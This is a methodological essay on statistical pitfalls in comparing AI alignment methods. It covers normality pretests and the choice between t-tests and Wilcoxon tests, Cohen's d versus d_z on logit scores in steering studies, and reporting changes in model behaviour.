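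Suppose the paired differences have a true mean of zero but a long right tail, because method B does slightly worse than A on most items and much better on a few. An exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero has this shape. To keep the arithmetic simple, we replace the Shapiro–Wilk test with a cruder check that fails any sample containing a value more than two standard deviations above the true mean.

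About 8% of samples of 50 items pass this check. They lack the large gains that should balance the many small losses, so their mean is typically 0.16 standard deviations below zero. Their values also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 instead of 1. Both changes push the t statistic away from zero, so it centres on about −1.6. Roughly a third of the samples that pass give a significant result, almost always in favour of A.

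The real pretest works in a similar way. Rochon and Kieser (2011), in *A closer look at the effect of preliminary goodness-of-fit testing for normality*, found that screening can change the distribution of the means and standard deviations of samples that pass. When the population is skewed, it also changes the correlation between the two. They also found that the excess of false positives on skewed data can be even larger for one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction.

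### Simulations with two independent groups

Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, simulated the whole rule for two independent groups. They drew samples of 10 to 50 per group from normal, uniform and exponential distributions, with no true difference between the groups, and ran the pretest at significance levels of 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. For each setting, they collected 10,000 pairs of samples that passed the pretest and 10,000 that failed. They also ran the complete procedure on 100,000 unselected pairs.

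The table gives false positive rates for 30 observations per group when each group had to pass a pretest at the 5% level.

| Distribution | t-test, no pretest | t-test after passing | Mann–Whitney after failing | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 4.7% | 15.3% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Uniform | 5.2% | 4.0% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Normal | 4.9% | 5.0% | 6.2% | 5.1% |

The t-test without a pretest had about the right false positive rate even on exponential data. Among exponential samples that passed the pretest, the rate tripled, and it rose with sample size, from 7.9% with 10 per group to 18.8% with 50. The researchers also tried a single pretest on the pooled residuals (each value minus its group's mean). Samples that passed this pretest had a much higher false positive rate, 61% for exponential samples of 30 per group and 13% for uniform ones.

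The whole procedure still had a false positive rate close to 5%, because the samples with the worst error rates hardly ever occur. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall rate = P(pass) × rate after passing + P(fail) × rate after failing

With 30 exponential values per group, very few pairs of samples pass the normality check, so nearly all are compared with the Mann–Whitney test, which works correctly here. Rochon and colleagues conclude that the rule is formally wrong but does little harm in the cases they studied, and that it is at worst unnecessary.

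In *Preliminary Tests of Normality When Comparing Three Independent Samples*, Lantz, Andersson and Manfredsson (2016) got similar results when they used a normality pretest to choose between an ANOVA and its rank-based counterpart, the Kruskal–Wallis test. Overall false positive rates stayed between 4.8% and 5.7%. They even recommend the two-stage rule, because its power was usually close to that of whichever test was better for the distribution.

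These results are a fair answer to critics who quote only the error rates for samples that pass the normality test, because a researcher who runs one experiment and follows the rule faces the overall error rate. But both studies simulated independent groups, whereas comparing two alignment methods on the same items gives a single sample of paired differences.

### Simulations with one sample

Schucany and Ng (2006) found that a normality pretest made the one-sample t-test's false positive rate worse on exponential data and too low on uniform data. Zhu, Chakraborti and Dovoedo repeated their simulation in *Do Preliminary Tests Validate the Main Tests?*, using more distributions and samples of 5 to 50 observations. They estimated the false positive rate without a pretest from 10,000 samples, and the rate after a pretest from 10,000 samples that had passed it.

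On normal data and two symmetric, bell-shaped distributions with heavier tails, the false positive rate stayed around 5% with or without the pretest. On exponential data with five observations, it was above 10% in both cases. With 50 observations, the rate fell to about 7% without the pretest but rose above 20% among samples that passed it. For a less skewed distribution, a gamma with shape 3, the rate among samples of 50 that passed was about 8%.

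This matters for benchmarks because skew depends on how the two methods differ. If they behave identically on every item, the paired differences are distributed symmetrically around zero, and the pretest does little harm to the false positive rate. Skew appears when a method changes a few items a lot and many items slightly in the other direction. These changes can average out to zero, and a team testing whether a method improves the average needs a test that works in that case.

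Zhu and colleagues did not simulate what happens to the samples that fail the normality check. In the two-group simulations, these samples kept the overall rate near 5% because both groups had the same distribution, which is all the Mann–Whitney test requires. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is stricter. Its null hypothesis is that the paired differences are symmetric around zero, so skewed differences violate it even when their mean is zero.

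### A mean of zero and a significant rank test

Suppose the team with 50 dangerous requests again collects ten answers per request from each method, and gets these results:

| Requests | Change in declined answers from A to B | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | one more in ten | +10 points |
| 8 | none | 0 |
| 6 | six fewer in ten | −60 points |

Method B declined 36 more times on the first group of requests and 36 fewer times on the last, so both methods declined the same number in total and the mean paired difference is zero. A paired t-test gives p = 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to 6.4 points.

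The Wilcoxon test drops the 8 unchanged requests and ranks the other 42 by the size of the change. The 36 small gains tie at rank 18.5 and the 6 large losses tie at rank 39.5. Each loss is six times as large as a gain, but its rank is only about twice as high. The ranks of the gains add up to 666 and those of the losses to 237, which gives p = 0.004 in favour of B.

Both calculations are correct, but they test different quantities. The t-test is about the mean, which determines how many dangerous answers reach users if every kind of request is equally common. The Wilcoxon test is closer to a test of the pseudomedian, which is the median of the averages of all possible pairs of differences, including each difference paired with itself. In this example the pseudomedian is 10 points. The choice of test changes the estimand when the differences are skewed, but not when their distribution is symmetric,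 because the mean, median and pseudomedian are then equal.

These 50 differences are far from normal, so the two-stage rule would select the Wilcoxon test. The team would then report that B is significantly safer, although B produced as many dangerous answers as A and did much worse on six requests.

Researchers often describe the Wilcoxon test as a test of medians, which is also correct only under symmetry. *ADPO* (2025), a paper on a version of direct preference optimization, reports mean scores over ten random seeds but states the null hypothesis of its Wilcoxon test as a median difference of zero. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which measures language models' moral judgments, ran both tests and got very similar results. It attributes this to the mean and median being very similar when answers lie between 1 and 7. That may well be true of its data, but a bounded scale does not guarantee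 it. For example, if 51% of answers are 7 and 49% are 1, the median is 7 and the mean is about 4.

The Mann–Whitney test has its own estimand, roughly whether a random score from one group tends to exceed a random score from the other. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019) report in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?* that Fay and Proschan list 15 ways to define the hypotheses when choosing between this test and the two-sample t-test, and that the better test can depend on which definition a researcher adopts.

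The change of estimand can be much more harmful than the selection of unusual samples. If paired differences follow the exponential distribution with a mean of zero, a normal approximation gives these rates at which the Wilcoxon test reports a difference:

| Items | Wilcoxon test reports a difference |
|---|---|
| 30 | 16% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 38% |
| 200 | 64% |

Almost every exponential sample of 50 or more fails the Shapiro–Wilk test, so from that size these rates are very close to the two-stage rule's overall false positive rates for a claim about the mean. Running the t-test without a pretest would have given about 7% at 50 items. False positives also become more frequent as the benchmark grows, because a larger sample makes the asymmetry easier to detect. The exponential distribution is strongly skewed, but even for the less skewed gamma distribution, using the Wilcoxon test on every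 sample of 50 would give about 11%.

The reassuring overall rates from the two-group simulations therefore carry over to paired benchmark data only when the paired differences are symmetric, and in that case the t-test already works well.

### Too few items to fail, or too many to pass

With a small sample, the pretest has little power, so a pass is weak evidence that the data are normal. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) reports Shapiro–Wilk tests on 12 sets of seven paired differences. None rejected normality, but the paper notes that the test has low power at this size. It reports both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test, and in two cases only the t-test's p-value is below 0.05 (0.0494 against 0.0625, and 0.0497 against 0.1094). A researcher following the two-stage rule would have reported only the t-test, and both results would have looked significant before any correction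 for multiple tests.

Some comparisons have even fewer pairs. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) tested how well models detect stereotypes in different cultures and averaged results over five random seeds. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value from a Wilcoxon test is 0.031 one-sided and 0.0625 two-sided. At the 0.05 level, the one-sided test can therefore reach significance only if all five differences favour the same method, and the two-sided test never can. If a researcher applied the two-stage rule to five paired scores, the pretest would partly determine whether a significant result was possible.

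The pretest has the reverse problem on large samples, where it detects departures from normality that do not affect the t-test. The t-test needs the sample mean to be approximately normal, and with enough items this is true for many distributions that are not normal themselves. Benchmark scores cannot be exactly normal anyway. With ten answers per item, a paired difference can take only 21 values, and with enough items the Shapiro–Wilk test will reject normality for that reason alone. (Single pass/fail answers call for McNemar's test instead.)

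*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) changed its planned analysis after checking for normality. The study had about 200 people and two language models, each run 210 times, rate a fictional person, and compared the ratings. The researchers had preregistered t-tests, but all three sets of ratings failed the Shapiro–Wilk test, so the researchers made rank tests their primary analysis. They still reported the t-tests, which led to the same conclusions. Ratings on a short scale were never going to be normal, and the researchers could have taken this into account when they wrote the plan.

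A pretest can also correctly reject normality and still lead to the less powerful test. In simulations by Rochon and colleagues with 50 observations per group, the t-test detected a shift between two uniform distributions 93.0% of the time, and the Mann–Whitney test 89.2%. Because the two-stage rule correctly rejected normality in most samples, it usually used the Mann–Whitney test, and its power was 89.4%.

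### When a pretest can help

Shamsudheen and Hennig give the best defence of pretesting. They accept that the pretest changes the behaviour of the main test. Even normal data stop being exactly normal once researchers discard the samples that fail. But they argue that the simulations are biased against pretesting because each one uses a single distribution. If all data are normal, one should always use the t-test, and if all data have heavy tails, one should always use a rank test. A pretest is useful only to someone who encounters both kinds of data and doesn't know which kind they have.

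They model this by supposing that a dataset comes from a normal distribution with probability λ and from some other distribution with probability 1 − λ. Let D₁ be the t-test's advantage in power on normal data, and D₂ the rank test's advantage on the other kind. If the pretest's result is independent of the main tests' results, there is a value of λ at which the two tests have equal average power, and at that point the two-stage rule beats both by

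D₁D₂/(D₁ + D₂) × (pretest's rejection rate on the other data − its rejection rate on normal data)

In their own example, which mixes normal data with a heavy-tailed t distribution, the rule had more power than either test for most values of λ.

The gain is real, but it is usually small. The simulations by Lantz and colleagues supply numbers for a medium-sized effect with 30 observations in each of three groups:

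| Distribution | ANOVA | Kruskal–Wallis | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.2% | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| Laplace (heavy tails) | 54.8% | 68.6% | 66.6% |

Here D₁ is 2.4 points and D₂ is 13.8 points. A perfect pretest could gain at most 2.1 points over the better of the two tests. The actual gain peaks at about 1.8 points, when 85% of datasets are normal. When half the datasets are normal, the two-stage rule has 60.4% power, compared with 60.2% for the Kruskal–Wallis test alone.

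Shamsudheen and Hennig list four conditions for pretesting to be worthwhile, and small paired benchmarks meet them poorly. One condition is that the t-test is clearly better than the rank test on normal data, but its advantage is usually only a few points of power. Another is that the rank test is clearly better on the non-normal data researchers expect to see. This is plausible for paired differences with heavy tails, for example when most items barely change and a few change a lot in both directions.

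For skewed data, either the rank test or the parametric test can have more power. When Lantz and colleagues shifted exponential distributions without changing their shape, the rank test had a power of 84.8% and the ANOVA 56.4% in the same setting as above. Rochon and colleagues compared two exponential distributions with different rates, which differ in both mean and spread. With 30 observations per group, the t-test had a power of 72.1% and the rank test 61.2%. A normality pretest would lead to the rank test in both cases. If the estimand is a mean, the Wilcoxon test's extra power is no advantage when the test also rejects for asymmetry alone.

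The pretest should also distinguish the two kinds of data well, which it doesn't with seven or even 20 items. Finally, its result should be nearly independent of the main tests' results. The one-sample simulations suggest that this is roughly true for symmetric data but far from true for skewed data.

Shamsudheen and Hennig acknowledge most of these difficulties. They think researchers should replace normality tests with checks that detect only the departures for which the alternative test helps, mainly heavy tails. These checks might be useful for paired benchmark scores, but researchers would first have to agree that the two tests have the same estimand.

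### Fixing the estimand and the test in advance

A team can avoid the problem by deciding what it wants to estimate before it sees any scores. For the 50 dangerous requests, this is the average change in the share of declined answers, so the planned analysis should be a paired t-test with a confidence interval for the mean. If the team instead wants to know whether B does better on most requests, it could plan to report and test the share of requests that improved. The Wilcoxon test is reasonable when the team has good reason to expect symmetric differences or is interested in the pseudomedian. Results from an earlier benchmark or a pilot study can inform this choice because they are separate from the main test's data.

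*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) follows roughly this approach. It ranks models by accuracy, which is an average, so it uses paired t-tests, and it repeats the analysis with Wilcoxon tests as a check. Both tests gave the same intervals for the models' ranks except when the units were whole subjects rather than single questions. Reporting both tests is useful as long as the researchers have said beforehand which one is primary. Otherwise, they can pick the one with the smaller p-value.

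With very few items, a permutation test is another option. *CoWriter* includes one for how often participants engaged with the system. The researchers swapped the labels of the two systems within each participant's pair of sessions, in every possible combination (16,384 for 14 pairs), and recalculated the difference each time. For two alignment methods, this is an exact test of whether they behave identically on every item, but not of whether they are equal on average, because skewed differences can affect it too.

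Even without a pretest, the t-test can produce too many false positives. Its false positive rate was above 10% for five observations from an exponential distribution, and choosing a different standard test does not solve the problem with so small a sample. A team that expects strong skew can add items or consider a bootstrap interval, though the bootstrap has its own problems on small benchmarks. The team should also plot the paired differences, but should not use the plot to choose the primary test. In the example, a plot would show the six requests on which B declined far fewer answers, and the team should report those requests whatever the p-value.

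## Cohen's d on logit scores: steering a model's moral judgments

A p-value does not measure how large a difference is, so researchers usually also report an effect size. The most common one is Cohen's d, a mean difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. But when researchers compare two methods on the same items, they can divide by any of several standard deviations, and the choice can easily double or triple d. When the scores are logits, d can also be large even if the model's answers barely change.

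*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used activation steering to change the moral judgments of a small Qwen model. Each item describes an action and asks whether it is acceptable. Half the items mention a rule ("Given the social rule that you should be careful around animals you don't know") and the other half ask about outcomes. In each half, the source benchmarks label 60 actions acceptable and 60 unacceptable, which gives four groups of 60 items.

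To find a steering direction, Shi trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of question. Shi then added a vector in that direction to the activations at the last token of each prompt, in the tenth of the model's 28 layers. The score is the logit difference between "Acceptable" or "Yes", in either capitalisation, and "Unacceptable" or "No", so a positive shift means steering made the model more inclined to accept the action.

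| Items | Steering | Mean shift in logits | Standard deviation | Published d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule question, acceptable action | forward | +2.03 | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| Rule question, unacceptable action | forward | +2.88 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Outcome question, acceptable action | reverse | −0.64 | 1.61 | −0.40 |
| Outcome question, unacceptable action | reverse | −1.38 | 1.21 | −1.14 |

The abstract gives the effect as "Cohen's d > 1.0" but omits that accuracy on the 240 items rose only from 0.613 to 0.650, a net gain of nine correct answers. Eight of the nine came from outcome questions about acceptable actions, where the model's correct answers rose from 11 to 19 out of 60. The largest d in the table, 1.66, is for unacceptable actions that steering made the model more willing to accept, so it measures a shift towards the wrong answer.

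Shi mainly wanted to know whether the direction has any influence on the model's judgments, and a consistent logit shift is good evidence of that. In a useful control at a somewhat lower steering strength, the chosen direction moved the logit difference by 1.72 on average, ignoring sign, while two random directions moved it by 0.78 and 0.64. However, for rule questions about acceptable actions, one table gives a shift of +2.03 and another gives −1.08, apparently for the same layer and steering strength. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the size of d is better established than the sign of the effect.

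### Which standard deviation

The standard deviations in the table describe how much the shift varies from item to item. Paired t-tests with those standard deviations reproduce the published t statistics (7.91 for the first row), which confirms this. When Cohen's d is calculated with this kind of standard deviation, statisticians call it d_z.

The more familiar version of Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation of the scores, usually pooled over the two conditions. Another version, Glass's delta, uses only the baseline condition's standard deviation. The contemplative prompting result on AILuminate, d = 0.96, used the pooled standard deviation, so it is not comparable with Shi's 1.03 despite the similar values.

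The formula for the variance of a paired difference gives the relation between the two versions. If the scores have the same standard deviation σ under both methods and correlate at r, the variance of the shifts is 2σ²(1 − r). Dividing the mean shift by the square root of this gives:

d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

| Correlation r | d_z for a d of 0.5 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
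| 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 0.99 | 3.54 | 7.07 |

In steering studies, scores with and without steering are often highly correlated, because the same model answers the same questions and the steering is modest. The paper does not give the standard deviation of the scores, so readers cannot convert its d_z into the familiar d. If the standard deviation were 4 logits in both conditions, the correlation would be 0.88 and the shift of 2.03 logits would have a d of 0.51, a medium effect by the usual convention instead of a large one.

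A very small effect can also have an enormous d_z. Some model providers let users add a fixed bias to a token's logit. Adding 0.1 to the logit of "Acceptable" on every item would move a probability of 0.50 only to 0.525. But because every item shifts by the same amount, the standard deviation of the shifts is zero and d_z is infinite. If the shifts averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, d_z would be 10.

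d_z is still a valid statistic. It measures how consistent a shift is relative to its size, and it is the right one for planning a paired experiment, because the t statistic equals d_z times the square root of the number of items. With a d_z of 1.03, about ten items would give 80% power. The mistake is to interpret d_z using the conventions for small and large effects that people normally apply to differences between scores.

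### What a shift of two logits does to the answers

Shi chose logits because the model's probabilities were extreme. On 59% of the benchmark items, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, so changes in probability would be negligible while changes in logits "remain meaningful".

The first part of this argument is correct. Whether the logit shifts are meaningful depends on what the researcher wants to know and on where the items start:

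| Probability before | After a shift of +2 logits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 35.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 38.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

If the model always gives its more probable answer, a shift of +2 logits changes that answer only for items whose probability starts between 0.12 and 0.50. An item at 0.10 needs a shift of 2.2 logits to reach 0.50. So if the two sets of answers take up nearly all the probability, a uniform shift of 2.03 logits would change no answers on the 59% of items below 0.1. The small changes in probability that led the study to use logits also help explain the small change in accuracy.

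Logits have an advantage when the behaviour is rare and serious. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 times, a logit shift of +2 raises this to about seven times in 1,000. Counting answers on a 60-item benchmark would not reveal the difference, but over a million such requests it means more than 6,000 additional dangerous answers. A moral benchmark that asks for a one-word verdict doesn't measure behaviour of this kind, and even for rare behaviour, the estimated probabilities are easier to understand than an average logit.

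Other items in the study show that steering can shift logits without changing answers. Shi wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the outcomes point to opposite verdicts. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a medicine and must choose between a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a 10-year-old with more years to live. On the ten outcome questions, steering shifted the logit difference by an average of 2.61 but changed no answers. On the ten rule questions, it corrected three wrong answers and changed no others, raising accuracy from 0.4 to 0.7.

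Shi concludes that the direction affects the two kinds of question differently, since a general push towards acceptance should have changed answers in both groups. But a general push changes answers only on items whose scores start close enough to zero. Shi suggests that the model was too confident on the outcome questions for steering to change its verdicts, in which case a uniform push would produce the same pattern. In the doctor scenario, the correct answer to the rule question is also "Acceptable". If most of the rule questions are like that one, a general push towards acceptance would correct errors there. With three changed answers, all in the same direction, the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.25, so the pattern could easily be chance.

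A method can produce a large d_z just by making the model more confident. Suppose three items have logits of −3, −1 and −2, and a method doubles them to −6, −2 and −4. Halving the temperature would do the same to a choice between two tokens. The shifts are −3, −1 and −2, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so d_z is −2. This is a huge effect by the usual conventions, but the model preferred "Unacceptable" on all three items both before and after the change. Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence as well as its opinions, and a mean logit shift does not separate the two.

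### Items that move the wrong way

An average shift also doesn't show how many items moved in the opposite direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. They built each steering vector from 250 questions by averaging the difference between the model's activations when the prompt ended in an answer that showed the behaviour and when it ended in one that did not. They tested the vector on 500 other questions.

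The researchers tried seven ways of writing the prompts that produced the vectors. All seven shifted the logit difference in the intended direction when averaged over the datasets. But steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Braun and colleagues found that they could partly predict these failures from the training data. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions. The average was a poor guide to any single question when the differences varied widely in direction. The experiment covers one fairly old model and one steering method, so the share of one third may not hold elsewhere. That figure also includes questions whose logit difference moved the wrong way but too little to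 change the answer.

If the shifts are roughly normally distributed, d_z gives an estimate of the share of items that moved against the average. A d_z of 1.03 implies about 15%, 0.43 implies about a third, and 0.40 implies about 35%. The estimate can be badly wrong when the shifts aren't normal, and it is easy to count the items instead when the data are available.

The average logit change can have the opposite sign from the change in behaviour. For example, a model might be very sure that the action is unacceptable on 36 of 60 items, with a logit of −6, and lean slightly towards acceptance on the other 24, at +0.5. Steering then raises the first group by 4 logits, to −2, and lowers the second by 1, to −0.5.

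The mean shift is +2.0 logits, with a standard deviation of 2.47. This gives a d_z of 0.81 and a p-value far below 0.001 in favour of more acceptance. But if the model always gives its more probable answer, it accepts 24 actions before steering and none afterwards. If it samples its answers, the average probability of acceptance falls from 25% to 22%. The mean logit rises because large increases on actions the model still rejects outweigh the smaller decreases that took the 24 accepted actions below zero.

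### Clipped probabilities and small samples

Logits become infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. This rarely happens with log-probabilities taken directly from a model, but it happens often when a team estimates probabilities by counting answers, because many items pass ten times out of ten. The usual solution is to clip the probabilities, for example by replacing 1 with 0.999, but the choice of limit is arbitrary and can strongly affect the result.

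Suppose a model passes each of ten items five times in ten. Under a new method, nine of the items pass six times in ten and one passes every time. The pass rate rises by 14 points, whichever limit the team chooses. The logit results depend on it:

| Replace 1 with | Logit of the perfect item | Mean shift | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 1.75 | 0.41 |

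A stricter limit more than doubles the mean shift but reduces d_z by a third, because the one extreme item increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the mean. A common alternative is to add 0.5 to the counts of both passes and failures before taking the logit, which gives the perfect item a logit of 3.04. The result then depends on the number of answers, as it should, since ten passes out of ten are weaker evidence of perfection than 1,000 out of 1,000. This correction is still a convention, so a paper that uses logits of counts should state which convention it followed and whether its conclusion holds under another.

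Small samples add a bias of their own. A sample standard deviation is sometimes too low and sometimes too high, but dividing by one that is too low raises d by more than dividing by one that is too high reduces it. On average, d is therefore too large. Hedges' correction multiplies it by approximately

1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)

where df is the degrees of freedom, or n − 1 for a d_z based on n items. The correction is 0.987 for 60 items, 0.914 for ten and 0.80 for five. It matters most for comparisons of a handful of training runs, and it would shrink the d_z of −2 from the three-item example to −1.14.

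Shi's published standard deviations divide by n instead of n − 1, which makes d slightly larger. Fixing this and applying Hedges' correction reduces d from 1.03 to 1.01. The sampling uncertainty is much larger than this bias, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.3. Hedges' correction also doesn't change the choice of denominator, so a corrected d_z still divides by the standard deviation of the paired differences.

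### Comparing log-odds across benchmarks and models

Reporting the change in log-odds avoids the choice of standard deviation, but the result is still hard to compare between studies. As the sociologist Carina Mood explained in *Logistic Regression* (2010), the size of a log-odds effect depends on how much the outcome varies for reasons the analysis leaves out, even when those reasons have nothing to do with the treatment. Two studies can therefore get different log-odds effects for a treatment that works identically in both.

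On benchmarks, the variation left out is often the difficulty of the items. Imagine a method that adds exactly 2 logits to every item:

| Benchmark | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change in log-odds of the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items start at 0.50 | 50% | 88% | 2.00 |
| Half start at 0.12, half at 0.88 | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |
| Half start at 0.02, half at 0.98 | 50% | 56% | 0.23 |

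A researcher who compared only the last column would think the method worked nearly nine times better on the first benchmark than on the third, although it had the same effect on every item. Averaging the items' own logit shifts gives 2.00 for each benchmark, so a paper has to make clear whether it reports this average or the figure in the last column. Logistic mixed models estimate something closer to the average. The pass rates also differ between benchmarks, but that difference is real, because the method changes fewer answers when most items are very easy or very hard. For this sort of reason, Mood suggests reporting average changes in probability, among other remedies.

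Logits can also differ in scale between language models. If one model's logits are always twice as large as another's, both models prefer the same answers, but a shift of +2 is only half as effective in the first. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores cancels the factor of two, so the ordinary d would be equal for two models that respond in the same way. Standardising fails when the method itself changes the scale, as in the example of the doubled logits.

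### Effect sizes of 11 and above 7

Some published values of d for measures other than logit scores are so large that the denominator is the first thing to check. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report a d of 10.98. They asked language models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight solved examples in the prompt. With two examples, a small Llama model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy between 0 and 1) rose from 0.525 to 0.866.

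That is a big improvement. But a difference of 0.341 gives a d of 10.98 only if the standard deviation is 0.031. Dwivedi and Soni warn readers not to take the value literally, and attribute it to near-zero variance when the prompt had no examples, because the model failed so consistently. This explanation is hard to accept. If a model classifies roughly half the articles correctly, the right-or-wrong scores of single articles have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the maximum possible. Calculating d from the standard deviations of these scores in both conditions gives about 0.8.

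The denominator looks much more like the standard error of the whole F1 score. The paper's bootstrap intervals imply standard errors of about 0.033 and 0.023 for the two conditions, close to the 0.031 needed for the calculation.

Two other results in the paper also suggest that the denominator is a standard error. For a Gemini model, Dwivedi and Soni report a d of 1.70, which is very large on their scale, but their permutation test gives p = 0.23. With 200 articles per condition, a true d of 1.70 would give a p-value very close to zero. If the denominator is a standard error, dividing d by √2 gives a z statistic of 1.20, for which p is 0.23. For GPT-4o-mini, d is 2.14 and the same calculation gives p = 0.13, close to the published value of 0.12.

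Dividing by a standard error makes d about √200, or 14, times too large here, and the factor grows with the number of items. A team could double this d by testing four times as many articles, without changing the model. Unlike a test statistic, an effect size should stabilize as the sample grows.

The other extreme value comes from the contemplative prompts. In the third version of their paper, Laukkonen and colleagues report a d above 7 for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so a d above 7 requires a standard deviation below about 14 points. Single moves vary far more than this unless the model almost always makes the same choice. If each observation were one move, cooperation would have to rise from about 2% to about 98% for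 d to exceed 7.

A d above 7 is much easier to reach when each observation is the average of a whole game. Two games between the same model and the same fixed opponent may be almost identical, particularly at a low temperature. If average cooperation rises from 50% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between games, d is 8. The denominator then measures variation between repeated games, which has little to do with how differently the model treats different opponents.

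A small replication shows how the choice affects one set of results. In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, Shimo had models play 20 rounds against each of six fixed strategies, once with the contemplative instructions and once without. This hobby project ran a single trial per model, so it is weak evidence about the prompts, but it illustrates the arithmetic well. A small Qwen model's cooperation rate rose from 52.5% to 99.2%, a larger change than in many published experiments. Shimo calculated a d of only 1.11, using a binomial approximation for the standard deviation.

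| What the standard deviation describes | Standard deviation | d for the rise of 46.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, by a binomial approximation (published) | about 42 points | 1.11 |
| Change in cooperation from opponent to opponent | 51 points | 0.91 |
| Average cooperation from one repeat to the next (if it were 5 points) | 5 points | 9.3 |

The raw results are far more informative than any of these values. Against three of the six opponents, the prompts made no difference because the model already cooperated in every round. Against an opponent that always defects, cooperation rose from 5% to 95%, and the model scored 1 point to the opponent's 96. Whether that counts as better alignment depends on the aim of the prompts, but a reader who saw only d would not know to consider this.

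### When standardised effects are useful

The best case for Cohen's d comes from meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies. One team may score answers from 0 to 100, another from 1 to 5, and a third by logit difference, so researchers can't average the raw effects. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its own study's scores puts them all on a common scale. Researchers can then estimate a typical effect and investigate why some studies find larger ones.

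This works only if every study uses the same kind of denominator. With a correlation of 0.9, the same finding can enter a meta-analysis as a d of 0.45 or a d_z of 1.0, so the average would partly reflect which version each team preferred. Dividing by a standard error would distort the average even more. The standard deviation also depends on the benchmark. An 8-point gain has a d of 0.4 if the standard deviation of item scores is 20 points and 0.8 if it is 10, so every method looks more effective on a benchmark of very similar items.

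A standard conversion from log-odds to d multiplies the change in log-odds by √3/π, or about 0.55. It assumes a logistic distribution behind the pass/fail outcomes and was designed for the log-odds of pass rates. Applying it to an average of item-level logit shifts can give a very different d, as it does on the benchmarks with mixed difficulty.

To support later meta-analyses, a paper needs to report the mean and standard deviation of the scores under each method, the correlation between the methods' scores, and the number of items. Readers can then calculate whichever version of d they need, so the paper doesn't have to make d its main result. If all the studies report pass rates, a meta-analysis can combine the differences in pass rates directly, without standardising them.

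### Reporting the change in behaviour

A paper that compares alignment methods should first give the difference in behaviour in its natural unit, with a confidence interval. In Shi's study, that difference is a 3.7-point rise in accuracy. Its uncertainty depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't give for the 240 items. Nine more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. This difference is significant on the mid-p version of McNemar's test only if no more than 19 answers changed in total. If 41 changed, 25 from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong, the Bonett–Price interval would run from −1.6 to 9.0 points.

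These counts are worth publishing in any case. Nine corrections with no new errors would be a modest but safe improvement. A method that corrected 60 answers and made 51 correct ones wrong would have the same accuracy but change nearly half of the model's verdicts, and a developer would want to know that before using it. Where the desired answer differs between groups of items, as it does for acceptable and unacceptable actions, papers should report the counts separately for each group. Otherwise a general push towards "yes" can look like better judgment, because it corrects answers in one group while the average hides the errors it adds in the other.

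The researchers should report logit shifts as evidence about the mechanism and call them logit shifts. The first row of the steering results would then show that the mean logit difference rose by 2.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.51 to 2.54 and a standard deviation of 1.97 between items. They should also report the share of items that moved the other way and the distribution of logits before steering, since that distribution determines how many answers a shift can change. If they also give a standardised effect, they should name the version and the standard deviation in its denominator.

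Reporting these results for the invented example of 60 moral judgments would make it obvious that the two measures conflict. The mean logit difference rose by 2.0, but 24 items moved in the opposite direction. All 24 changed answers went from "Acceptable" to "Unacceptable", so acceptance fell from 40% to 0%, a drop of 40 points (95% CI 26 to 52).

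## Many tests with false discovery rate correction: sycophancy training and single items

Studies of alignment methods often run dozens of significance tests because they compare several methods, models and measures. If no method has any effect and each test has a 5% false positive rate, 166 tests will give about eight significant results on average. A popular correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It works reasonably well for a set of comparisons between models, but badly when researchers test every benchmark item separately, because it can then miss an improvement that one overall test would easily detect.

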